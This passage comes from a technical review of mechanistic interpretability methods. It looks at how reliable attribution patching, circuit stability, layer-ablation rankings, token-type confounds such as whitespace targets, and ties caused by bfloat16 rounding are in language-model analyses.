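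Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let $m(a)$ be the readout metric as a function of one internal activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching would make to $a$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the exact effect and the estimate as

$$\Delta = m(a+\delta) - m(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a m \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ is the slope of the metric at the starting point, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components together. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges. It takes the difference in the sending component's output between the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient at the receiving component.

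The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the original and patched values. Suppose two tokens share all the probability, as in the earlier example, and a patch lowers the logit difference from 6 to 0. The correct token's probability falls by 0.498, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the estimated fall is 0.015.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. Using the slopes at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 raises the estimate to 0.37, and more points would bring it closer to the true value. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from nonlinear steps later in the network rather than from the patched component. They cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B by also measuring the curvature of the metric.

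### Resampling, new datasets and paraphrases

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025) tested how stable EAP-IG circuits are in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on the IOI, Greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

In GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-than, the exact edge effects had a standard deviation across prompts of about half their mean. For the approximate effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So the effects do vary between prompts, but the approximation exaggerates the variation. With a standard deviation of half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts would typically be off by about 5 percent.

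Next they built circuits from bootstrap samples (prompts drawn with replacement from one dataset), new datasets from the same kind of source, and paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
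| Llama, Greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Llama, subject-verb | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama Instruct, subject-verb | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| **Published average** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |
| **Average of the first five rows** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.80** |

The published averages are not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five combinations that all three tests share, the bootstrap looks even worse than it does in the published averages. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the circuit had a single edge.

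Bootstrap samples, which all come from one dataset, gave less stable circuits than entirely new datasets. This is strange, because averages over samples of the same size should in theory vary by about the same amount either way. On IOI, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts in the bootstrap test, but on only 15 percent with new datasets and 16 percent with paraphrases. Resampling alone should not quadruple the error. The bootstrap test probably used different underlying prompts, or a different number of them, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

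Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the analysis. They ran seven configurations on Llama Instruct, varying the EAP method, how it combined scores and the replacement value, and compared each circuit with the median circuit. On IOI the overlap ranged from 0.071 to 1, and on Greater-than from 0.086 to 1. The error varied little, with six of the seven Greater-than circuits disagreeing with the model on 19 or 20 percent of prompts, even though some had almost no edges in common. In the base Llama model, the IOI circuits ranged from 5 to 448 edges.

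The variation is not random, though. In GPT-2 small, 330 circuits found by varying several settings together used only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges. About half of those edges appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, while the edge from MLP 10 to the output appeared in 91.5 percent.

A last test replaced the usual intervention with random noise in the token embeddings of GPT-2 small. More noise generally reduced the overlap between circuits and increased their error. Above an amplitude of 0.5, however, the circuits became more stable but performed poorly, so a method can consistently produce bad circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest starting with an amplitude of 0.2 for such stress tests, and they want researchers to report stability figures routinely.

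### Templates that use different connections

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to separate the variation that comes from the method from the variation that comes from the model. Their improved method, CEAP, changes how EAP-IG weights its slopes. Divide the path between the two prompts into $K$ steps, and let $a^k$ and $g_k$ be the activation and the gradient at step $k$. For one number in the activation, the two scores are

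$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, but an activation may change mostly in one step. For example, if it goes from 0 to 0.9 while the slope is 1, and from 0.9 to 1 while the slope is 5, the metric changes by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG averages the two slopes and gives a score of 3.

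Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and built a circuit from each, keeping the templates separate. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits built with CEAP overlapped between samples at least as much as those built with EAP-IG, and matched the full model about equally well. A better scoring method can therefore remove some of the variation that comes from resampling prompts.

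Changing the template had a more persistent effect. One study built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them.

A plausible reason is that templates can require different computations even when they all test subject-verb agreement. In a prompt like "The keys that the guard", the verb has to agree with the last word, but in "The key from the guards" it has to agree with "key", so the model must carry information forward from an earlier position.

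Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of possible templates. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping these would merge their circuits. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but on one coding task, overlap with an unrelated task rose by a similar amount.

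IOI provides further evidence of template dependence. The prompts in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the IOI circuit, use both name orders. With A for the answer and B for the repeated name, "Mary and John … Mary … John" is BABA and "John and Mary … Mary … John" is ABBA. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) noted that earlier work had pooled the two orders, and found subtle differences between their circuits.

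Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this more systematically, using a method that traces each prompt's circuit from a single run without patching. They combined the two name orders with 15 surface wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order and showed no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording. How much a paraphrase changes the circuit therefore depends on the model. In a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by name order, then by language.

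Different circuits can share the same components. Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small moves the answer to the output in both name orders, ABBA and BABA, but responds to different input signals in each. In BABA prompts, the answer is the second of the two names, and several earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. In ABBA prompts, that mark would point to the wrong name, so the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The edges feeding the head therefore differ between the two orders, but ablating layer 9 would remove the head in both.

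### Extreme scores from small denominators

Wu and colleagues also looked at why a circuit can match the model well on average and score terribly on individual prompts. The usual score is a ratio. Let $Q$ be the change in the metric between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, measured for the full model and for the circuit alone. The unfaithfulness of the circuit is

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\,\right|$$

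A perfect circuit scores 0. One subject-verb prompt scored 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger one, although adding edges ought to help. Two invented prompts show how the ratio can mislead:

| Full model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |

A circuit can be closer to the full model on a prompt where its unfaithfulness score is much worse, because the score divides the gap between them by the full model's change. Wu and colleagues found that prompts on which this change was small tended to have high unfaithfulness but a smaller undivided gap. They argue that most of the extreme scores are harmless for this reason. The small denominator is only part of the explanation, because importance is also spread over more edges on prompts with a weak effect, so a circuit of fixed size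 leaves out a larger share of it.

In layer ablation, dividing each effect by the intact model's score on the same prompt can let a single prompt determine which layer ranks first. For example, a prompt with an intact logit difference of 0.01 can outweigh hundreds of others.

### Rewording an instruction

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. To check whether their circuits depended on the exact prompt, they wrote two new versions of each prompt. The milder version only rewords the instruction, changing "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The stronger version also renames the field labels, for instance from "Premise:" to "Statement A:". Both versions keep the text to be graded the same.

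They compared the results with a resampling baseline, for which they split the data into two random halves and built a circuit from each. The table shows the percentage overlap between the top 100 edges. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, in STS-B to rate how similar two sentences are, and in MNLI to decide whether one statement follows from another.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Reworded, with new labels |
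|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |
| **Average** | **65** | **62** | **42** |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. This holds on average, but on STS-B rewording caused a drop 16 to 18 points larger. The comparison probably understates the effect of wording, because each half of the data held fewer than 100 pairs of prompts, which makes its circuit noisier than one built from all the data. Renaming the labels clearly had a larger effect than resampling, with a further drop of about 20 points on average.

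Paraphrasing appears to have little effect in Méloux and colleagues' averages, mostly little effect in the judge study, and a large effect in Wu and colleagues' results. The studies disagree less than this suggests, because they changed different things. Rewording an instruction preserves the structure of the problem, whereas the subject-verb templates move the word that determines the answer. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits from single prompts, while the other two studies first averaged over many prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts.

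The choice of tasks also matters. Méloux and colleagues left subject-verb agreement out of their paraphrase test, and their prompts for that task all had the form "The [noun]". Wu and colleagues found their sharpest split on this task, between templates that Méloux and colleagues did not use. Wu and colleagues cite the earlier paper as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits, but its average under paraphrase, 0.799, is the highest of that paper's three averages.

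### Averages over mixed prompts

If a model uses different parts for different templates, an average over all the templates may not describe any of them. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, gives an example from IOI. Its author and a colleague had used a separately trained network to isolate a feature, meaning a direction in the model's activations. Interventions on the full set of IOI prompts supported the idea that the feature was important for the task, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA prompts.

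The same can happen to a layer. If a share $w$ of the prompts is BABA, the layer's average effect is

$$\mu_\ell = w\,\mu_\ell^{\text{BABA}} + (1-w)\,\mu_\ell^{\text{ABBA}}$$

Consider two invented layers:

| | BABA prompts | ABBA prompts | Average, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer P | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Layer Q | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Layer P ranks above layer Q in the pooled results, although removing it does nothing on half of the prompts. If fewer than 45 percent of the prompts were BABA, layer Q would rank first. Adding more prompts from the same mix would not reveal the problem, because it would only make the average of 1.0 more precise.

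The note's second example is steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. The average probability of the desired answer rose smoothly as the vector grew stronger, but it fell for a significant fraction of individual prompts.

The author recommends reporting the variance next to the mean. A high variance is only a warning, since it can have many causes. It is more informative to check how much of the variance is explained by a known property, such as name order. But the author warns that trying one property after another until something fits is p-hacking, which researchers can avoid by choosing the groups before they see the effects. For template-generated prompts, the groups are known in advance, and averaging each template separately requires no extra runs.

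### Tests on whole layers

Whole-layer tests are much rarer. The closest is *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026), which took 677 school mathematics problems and either changed the names or rewrote the numbers, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars", without changing the correct answers. The table shows how often a model solved the original problem but failed the altered one.

| Model | All changes | New names | New number format |
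|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates alone are a problem for layer rankings. If a new number format makes the model answer incorrectly, top-1 accuracy on that prompt is already zero before any layer is ablated, so ablation cannot lower it.

Han and colleagues studied 60 failures per model. They ran each altered problem and, one layer at a time, patched in the residual stream from the original problem at the positions where the two differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They infer that the failures pass through a narrow set of layers in Llama and are spread out in the other two models.

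Misaligned tokens may be a simpler explanation for the low numbers. Patching all the changed positions near the start of the network should almost recreate the original run, and so should usually restore the original answer. But a rewritten number can take up more tokens, and then the positions in the two prompts no longer line up. The patch also replaces the whole residual stream at those positions, so it doesn't isolate one layer's contribution.

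Han and colleagues also zeroed the attention part or the MLP part of each layer in turn. In Qwen, zeroing the MLP fixed 29 of the 60 failures in at least one layer, and zeroing the attention fixed 24. For Mistral the figures were 21 and 27. Some of these fixes may be luck, because each problem had 28 or 32 chances to be fixed. None of these experiments compares how the layers rank on the original problems with how they rank on the altered ones.

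Two studies of other layer measures found more stability. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) locates the layer where a model's internal representation is most compressed. In three models and four datasets, that layer stayed the same when the researchers shortened the prompt, added instructions or reordered the answer options. This measure involves no ablation, so a layer could remain the most compressed while its importance to the answer changed. Garcia found that rankings of neighbouring layer pairs from 20 prompts correlated at about 0.95 with those from 500, although the best single pair depended on the kind of text.

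Edge-level figures, such as the Jaccard index of 0.56 between circuits, cannot be used to estimate how well two layer rankings would agree. There are good reasons to expect layers to be more stable. A model has a few dozen layers, so researchers can ablate each one exactly and avoid the noise of attribution patching. Edges can also change while the layers stay the same, as with head 9.9. In the judge study, renaming the STS-B labels left Qwen's circuits with 32 percent of their edges in common but 51 percent of their components, and layers are coarser than components.

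The same kind of variation between prompts carries over to layer ablation, because it appears in exact edge effects as well as approximate ones. If a new template shifts enough work from one layer to another, the layer ranking will change, most easily in the middle, where scores are close together. A test would need to put the same names and objects into several templates and rank the layers for each template. It would then compare the agreement between those rankings with the agreement between rankings from random halves of a single template's prompts.

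## Can the tokens being scored create a false depth effect?

Two texts can seem to rely on different layers of a model because they differ in the kinds of tokens the model has to predict. Suppose disturbing a model's early layers harms its predictions more on worked mathematics solutions than on encyclopedia articles, but disturbing the late layers does not produce the same gap. A difference in tokens could cause this pattern and make the early layers appear to specialise in mathematics even if they do not. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, traced a result of this kind to blank spaces.

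### Why mathematics contains more spaces

The target token is the token the researcher checks the model's prediction against. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so " answer" is a single token, but the space before a number is often separate. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (2026) gives the splitting rules for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its rule for digits cannot include a leading space, so the space before a number becomes a separate piece. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 also separates this space and gives every digit its own token.

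Li and colleagues compared GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer, lone spaces made up 8.1 percent of the targets in GSM8K and 2.5 percent in Wikitext. An accuracy score averaged over all targets therefore gives spaces about three times as much weight in GSM8K as in Wikitext.

### How the comparison works

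The experiment disturbs bands of layers rather than single layers. The early band is the first third of the network and the late band is the last third, which in Qwen2.5-7B means layers 0–8 and 18–27. After every layer in the band, Li and colleagues blended the residual stream $h$ with its average $\bar{h}$ at the same layer and position over the texts of that corpus:

$$h' = 0.8\,h + 0.2\,\bar{h}$$

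They describe this as a mild perturbation, but its effect accumulates. If the layers added nothing, ten rounds of blending would leave only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent, of a text's difference from the average.

Li and colleagues also used an unusual scoring method, comparing the model's top guess for the next token with the token three places ahead. In "The answer is 9", a model that has read only "The" will probably guess " answer". But the third token ahead is the space before the 9, so the guess counts as wrong. Intact models got only about 2 percent of the space targets in GSM8K right.

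Damage is the accuracy lost by disturbing band $B$ on corpus $C$:

$$D_B(C) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{intact}}(C) - \mathrm{acc}_{B}(C)$$

With $E$ and $L$ for the early and late bands, and $G$ and $W$ for GSM8K and Wikitext, the depth contrast is a difference of differences:

$$K = \big[D_E(G) - D_E(W)\big] - \big[D_L(G) - D_L(W)\big]$$

A positive $K$ would suggest early-layer specialisation in mathematics. Li and colleagues computed it over all targets together and then separately for five types of token. Function words are those on a list of 106 common words such as "the" and "of", and content words are tokens that fit no other type.

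| Depth contrast | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All targets pooled** | **+0.0253** | **+0.0428** | **+0.0421** |
| Whitespace | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| Punctuation | −0.098 | −0.198 | −0.035 |
| Function words | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.015 |
| **Whitespace excluded** | **−0.0247** | **−0.0330** | **−0.0131** |

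A contrast of 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. In all three models, whitespace is the only token type with a positive contrast, and removing it changes the total from positive to negative. Number tokens, which have the most obvious connection to mathematics, have a negative contrast.

### The late layers produce the effect

The contrast on whitespace is positive because disturbing the late layers improved accuracy there. In GSM8K, late-band blending raised accuracy on spaces from about 2 percent to between 79 and 95 percent, depending on the model. In Wikitext, it changed accuracy on spaces by at most 16 points.

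With the late layers disturbed, a single space became the top guess at 70 to 91 percent of all GSM8K positions, whatever the target was, so the improvement doesn't reflect better predictions. A model that guessed a space everywhere would score 100 percent on space targets and zero on all others. On Wikitext, the most common guess was a comma or "and", which rarely matched a whitespace target.

Splitting Qwen's whitespace contrast into its early and late parts shows how misleading the total is:

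$$\underbrace{-0.1107 - (-0.0094)}_{\text{early: } -0.1013} \; + \; \underbrace{D_L(W) - D_L(G)}_{\text{late: } +0.6194} \; = \; +0.5181$$

Disturbing the early layers also raised accuracy on spaces, by 11 points in GSM8K and 1 point in Wikitext. The early part of the contrast is therefore negative, the opposite of what early specialisation would predict.

A model probably falls back on common tokens when it has little information about the context. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used a trained probe to read the prediction at each layer of an unmodified model. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 percent at the last layer. Blending towards the average also removes information about the particular text, so it may push the model towards predicting a space, which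 is the most frequent target in GSM8K.

### Giving both corpora the same mixture

To see how much the pooled result depends on the mix of tokens, Li and colleagues applied one set of proportions to both corpora. If $q(\tau)$ is the share of token type $\tau$ and $K_\tau$ is the depth contrast for that type, the reweighted total is

$$M(q) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,K_\tau$$

For Qwen, the calculation looks like this:

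| Target type | $K_\tau$ | Share in GSM8K | Share in Wikitext | Contribution at GSM8K's shares | Contribution at Wikitext's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | +0.5181 | 8.1% | 2.5% | +0.0421 | +0.0132 |
| Content words | −0.0077 | 37.4% | 49.2% | −0.0029 | −0.0038 |
| Numbers | −0.0181 | 22.5% | 6.7% | −0.0041 | −0.0012 |
| Punctuation | −0.0981 | 8.6% | 13.2% | −0.0085 | −0.0130 |
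| Function words | −0.0257 | 23.4% | 28.4% | −0.0060 | −0.0073 |
| **Total** | | | | **+0.0206** | **−0.0121** |

Both calculations use the same effects, shown in the second column, but their totals have opposite signs. The total changes sign when spaces make up between 4 and 5 percent of the targets, and one corpus has a smaller share of spaces than that while the other has a larger one.

Llama's total also turns negative with Wikitext's mixture, at −0.0116, but Gemma's stays positive at +0.0074. Gemma's whitespace contrast is so large that even a 2.7 percent share of spaces outweighs everything else. Reweighting alone would therefore not have revealed the problem in Gemma, which appeared when whitespace was excluded.

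The original pooled contrast, +0.0253, uses each corpus's own mixture. Li and colleagues split it into +0.0207 for the contrast at GSM8K's mixture, +0.0057 for the difference between the mixtures, and −0.0011 from averaging within each text first. The term for the difference between mixtures is slightly negative in Llama and Gemma. The pooled contrast would be positive in all three models even if both corpora had GSM8K's mixture, so arithmetically the difference between mixtures does not make it positive. The very large whitespace contrast matters more, and probably exists because spaces are common enough in GSM8K to become the default guess.

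This resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data reverses within every group. Here it reverses in four groups out of five.

### Checks on the whitespace explanation

Repeating the experiment on more models would not have revealed the error. The pooled contrast was positive in all five instruction-tuned models that Li and colleagues audited and in three base models, but all eight were tested on the same two corpora, so the token imbalance recurred in every test.

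To check whether the result depended on top-1 accuracy, Li and colleagues also used the target margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. Three tokens ahead, the contrast on whitespace was +1.7 logits in Qwen, +3.4 in Llama and +1.6 in Gemma, while the contrast on content words was negative in all three.

The results are less consistent with log probability. The whitespace contrast is still positive and the content-word contrast negative in every model, but the number contrast is positive in Llama and Gemma. Qwen's pooled contrast is −1.03, so a researcher who used log probability on Qwen would not have seen early specialisation.

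Token position was another possible explanation. In the sample for this check, about two thirds of GSM8K's whitespace targets came in the second half of the text, while Wikitext's were spread fairly evenly. Reweighting GSM8K to match Wikitext's positions left whitespace contrasts of +0.447, +0.791 and +0.626 in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The contrast was also positive for spaces at least 17 tokens from the final answer.

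Li and colleagues then varied the strength of the blending from 0.05 to 0.4. The contrast measured directly on all non-whitespace targets was not clearly above zero in any of the 15 combinations of model and strength. At 0.05, the pooled contrast also disappeared in Qwen and Gemma.

They also tried a deliberately bad definition of whitespace that included every token beginning with a space, which covers most ordinary words. This cut the whitespace contrast to about an eighth of its size, but it was still the largest positive one in every model.

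### Other pairs of corpora

The full analysis covers eleven pairs of corpora. Each cell below gives the pooled contrast followed by the contrast without whitespace. The second column is the first corpus's share of whitespace targets minus the second corpus's, averaged over the three tokenizers.

| Pair | Gap in whitespace (points) | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and TinyStories (children's stories) | +7.4 | +0.025 → −0.029 | +0.041 → −0.028 | +0.028 → −0.024 |
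| GSM8K and FACTOR-News (news) | +6.2 | +0.034 → −0.018 | +0.047 → −0.027 | +0.035 → −0.021 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) and Wikitext | +3.0 | +0.008 → −0.021 | +0.018 → −0.028 | +0.012 → −0.014 |
| MATH (competition problems) and Wikitext | +0.8 | −0.009 → −0.024 | +0.006 → −0.031 | +0.012 → −0.008 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) and AG News | +0.8 | +0.025 → +0.022 | −0.002 → −0.012 | 0.000 → −0.008 |
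| ARC (science questions) and Wikitext | −1.7 | +0.004 → +0.005 | −0.009 → −0.024 | +0.007 → +0.007 |

MATH fits the idea of early specialisation least well. If the early layers specialised in mathematics, the effect should also appear on harder mathematics, but the pooled contrast for MATH is small in Llama and Gemma and negative in Qwen. MATH also has only slightly more whitespace targets than Wikitext.

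Excluding whitespace does not remove every positive contrast. Before the exclusion, Qwen's contrast on SQuAD and AG News is as large as its contrast on GSM8K and Wikitext. Nearly all of the SQuAD and AG News contrast remains afterward, so whitespace does not cause it.

### Screening with the tokenizer alone

The imbalance is a property of the tokenized text, so a researcher can check for it before running the model. Li and colleagues propose a screen based on three measurements: the gap in the share of whitespace targets, the gap in average characters per token, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the two mixtures of token types.

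| Risk | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | At least 4.5 points more whitespace in the first corpus, at least 0.5 fewer characters per token, and a divergence of at least 0.01 |
| Low | Whitespace gap within 2 points and character gap within 0.35, in either direction |
| Medium | Not high or low, but at least 3 points more whitespace or at least 0.35 fewer characters per token |

Li and colleagues predicted that the depth contrast would be concentrated on whitespace if the rating was high but not if it was low. They fixed these conditions before disturbing any model on the new corpora, then scored five new pairs on three models each. All 15 results fell in the predicted range.

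The 15 successes are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only five pairs, and GSM8K is the first corpus in both high-risk pairs. GSM8K was also in the high-risk pair that Li and colleagues used to set the thresholds. The screen clearly detects GSM8K's formatting, but nobody has shown that it would detect a different high-risk corpus.

Source code is a known exception because most of its many whitespace targets are line breaks and indentation, which carry meaning. The screen yields no prediction when the first corpus is code with a large whitespace gap or a lot of this structural whitespace.

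### Which depth claims are affected

The huge whitespace contrast depends on both the kind of blending and the distance ahead. Li and colleagues also blended each text's activations with those of another text from the same corpus. These are the whitespace contrasts for GSM8K and Wikitext:

| Blend with | Tokens ahead | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus average | 3 | +0.518 | +0.821 | +0.715 |
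| Corpus average | 1 | −0.149 | +0.208 | +0.231 |
| Another text | 3 | −0.013 | −0.009 | +0.014 |
| Another text | 1 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

At one token ahead, which is ordinary next-token prediction, blending with the average still produces a sizeable positive whitespace contrast in two of the models, but blending with another text produces almost none.

Blending with another text creates a different problem. One token ahead, it gave a small positive contrast on content words, between +0.009 and +0.015, in all five models tested. Qwen's accuracy on content words in a closely related run shows where this comes from:

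| | GSM8K | Wikitext |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.877 | 0.390 |
| Early band disturbed | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| Late band disturbed | 0.074 | 0.048 |
| Early damage minus late damage | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The contrast is 0.024 − 0.013, or about +0.011. But Qwen had far more correct predictions to lose on GSM8K. As a share of intact accuracy, early damage exceeded late damage by 2.7 points on GSM8K and 3.3 points on Wikitext, so the order reverses. When Li and colleagues gave both corpora the same proportion of initially correct targets, the content-word contrast became indistinguishable from zero in every model.

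A contrast on numbers remained after the same adjustment in Llama (+0.029) and Gemma (+0.027). It is the study's best candidate for a real link between early layers and mathematical text, so the whitespace result does not rule out specialisation.

Some depth differences between kinds of token do seem to be real. Using their probe, Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia-6.9B or Llama-3-8B was going to predict a word like "the", that word first became the top guess around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Two corpora with different proportions of these words could therefore have different depth profiles even if the model handled each kind of word the same way in both.

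Circuits can also look more specialised than they are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept a copying task fixed and changed only how common the input tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In all but the smallest of five Pythia models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

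None of this directly refutes Nepal and colleagues, who conclude that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. They scored whole problems rather than single tokens, and the layers they identify are not early. They also report that Qwen still produced largely fluent text without its most critical layer, which makes a general breakdown less likely.

Which layers appear to matter for mathematics depends on the test. When Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, fell by at most 0.08, with the damage in the early and middle layers. On GSM8K, where the model had to write out its solutions, removing middle or deep layers caused sharp drops in accuracy.

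Single-layer rankings can have the same error whenever the score averages over every token of a text. As with mixed templates, changing the proportions of token types can change the order of the layers. The risk is much smaller in a task like IOI, where every target is a name. For ordinary text, Li and colleagues recommend saving the target token with each score, so that researchers can split the results by token type without rerunning the model.

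## What happens when layers tie or nearly tie?

When two layers have the same score, their order depends on a tie-breaking rule that the researcher may never have chosen. In the invented example, ablating either layer B or layer C lowers top-1 accuracy by 0.5, so they tie for first place. A program that looks for the largest value usually returns the first one it finds, which is B if the layers are listed as A, B, C, and C if they are listed as C, B, A. A program that sorts the layers from smallest to largest score, keeps tied layers in their listed order and takes the last one would return C for the first list and B for the second.

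### Where ties come from

Accuracy produces ties because it counts correct answers. On $n$ prompts it can take only $n+1$ values, from 0 to 1 in steps of $1/n$. If a researcher tests an 80-layer model on 50 prompts, some layers must tie because only 51 scores are possible. Many more layers will probably tie than this minimum requires, because removing most interior layers changes few answers and leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

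Ties also appear when a metric reaches its ceiling. If several layers score 100 percent on a test, the test cannot distinguish between them, however much they differ in other ways.

The last source is rounding. Many researchers run language models in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$, neighbouring BF16 numbers are $2^{k-7}$ apart. Logits between 16 and 32 are therefore rounded to multiples of 0.125, so two tokens with true logits of 20.05 and 19.95 both round to 20.

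In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that the top two tokens had exactly equal logits in 0.15 to 6.21 percent of predictions across 19 open models, depending on the model and text, with a median of 1.16 percent. To study small margins, Felicio recomputed the logits with the model's final step in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), which can distinguish much closer values. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) recommends a similar fix for search systems, where low-precision scores create false ties between documents.

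Pythia-70M is an extreme case. According to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), its logits share a large offset that doesn't affect the softmax. The median logit is 1061, and near that value BF16 can represent only multiples of 8, but the top two logits typically differ by 0.73. Running the model in BF16 raises its loss from 4.55 to 6.68. Storing the weights in BF16 but calculating in FP32 gives a loss of 4.56, so nearly all of the increase comes from the BF16 arithmetic.

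### How one token can break a tie between layers

A tie between tokens concerns one prompt, while a tie between layers concerns averages over all the prompts. The first can create or break the second. With layer C ablated, the logit difference on prompt 4 of the invented example is −0.1, so the model gets the answer wrong. Suppose it were +0.1 instead:

| | Drop in top-1 accuracy | Drop in logit difference |
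|---|---|---|
| Layer B | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Layer C, original | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Layer C, after the nudge | 0.25 | 0.90 |

A change of 0.2 logits on one prompt halves C's accuracy drop and leaves B alone in first place. The same change lowers C's average drop in logit difference by about 5 percent, but C still ranks above B on that metric.

If the logit difference were exactly 0, the two tokens would tie, and software that returns the first maximum would choose the one with the lower ID in the model's vocabulary. B would lead on accuracy if that token were correct and tie with C if it were wrong.

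Such errors may not average out over many prompts. In a subject-verb agreement task where the answer is always "is" or "are", the same word would win every tie. Using equal numbers of singular and plural prompts would help only if ties were equally common in both.

### A tie that looked like variation between seeds

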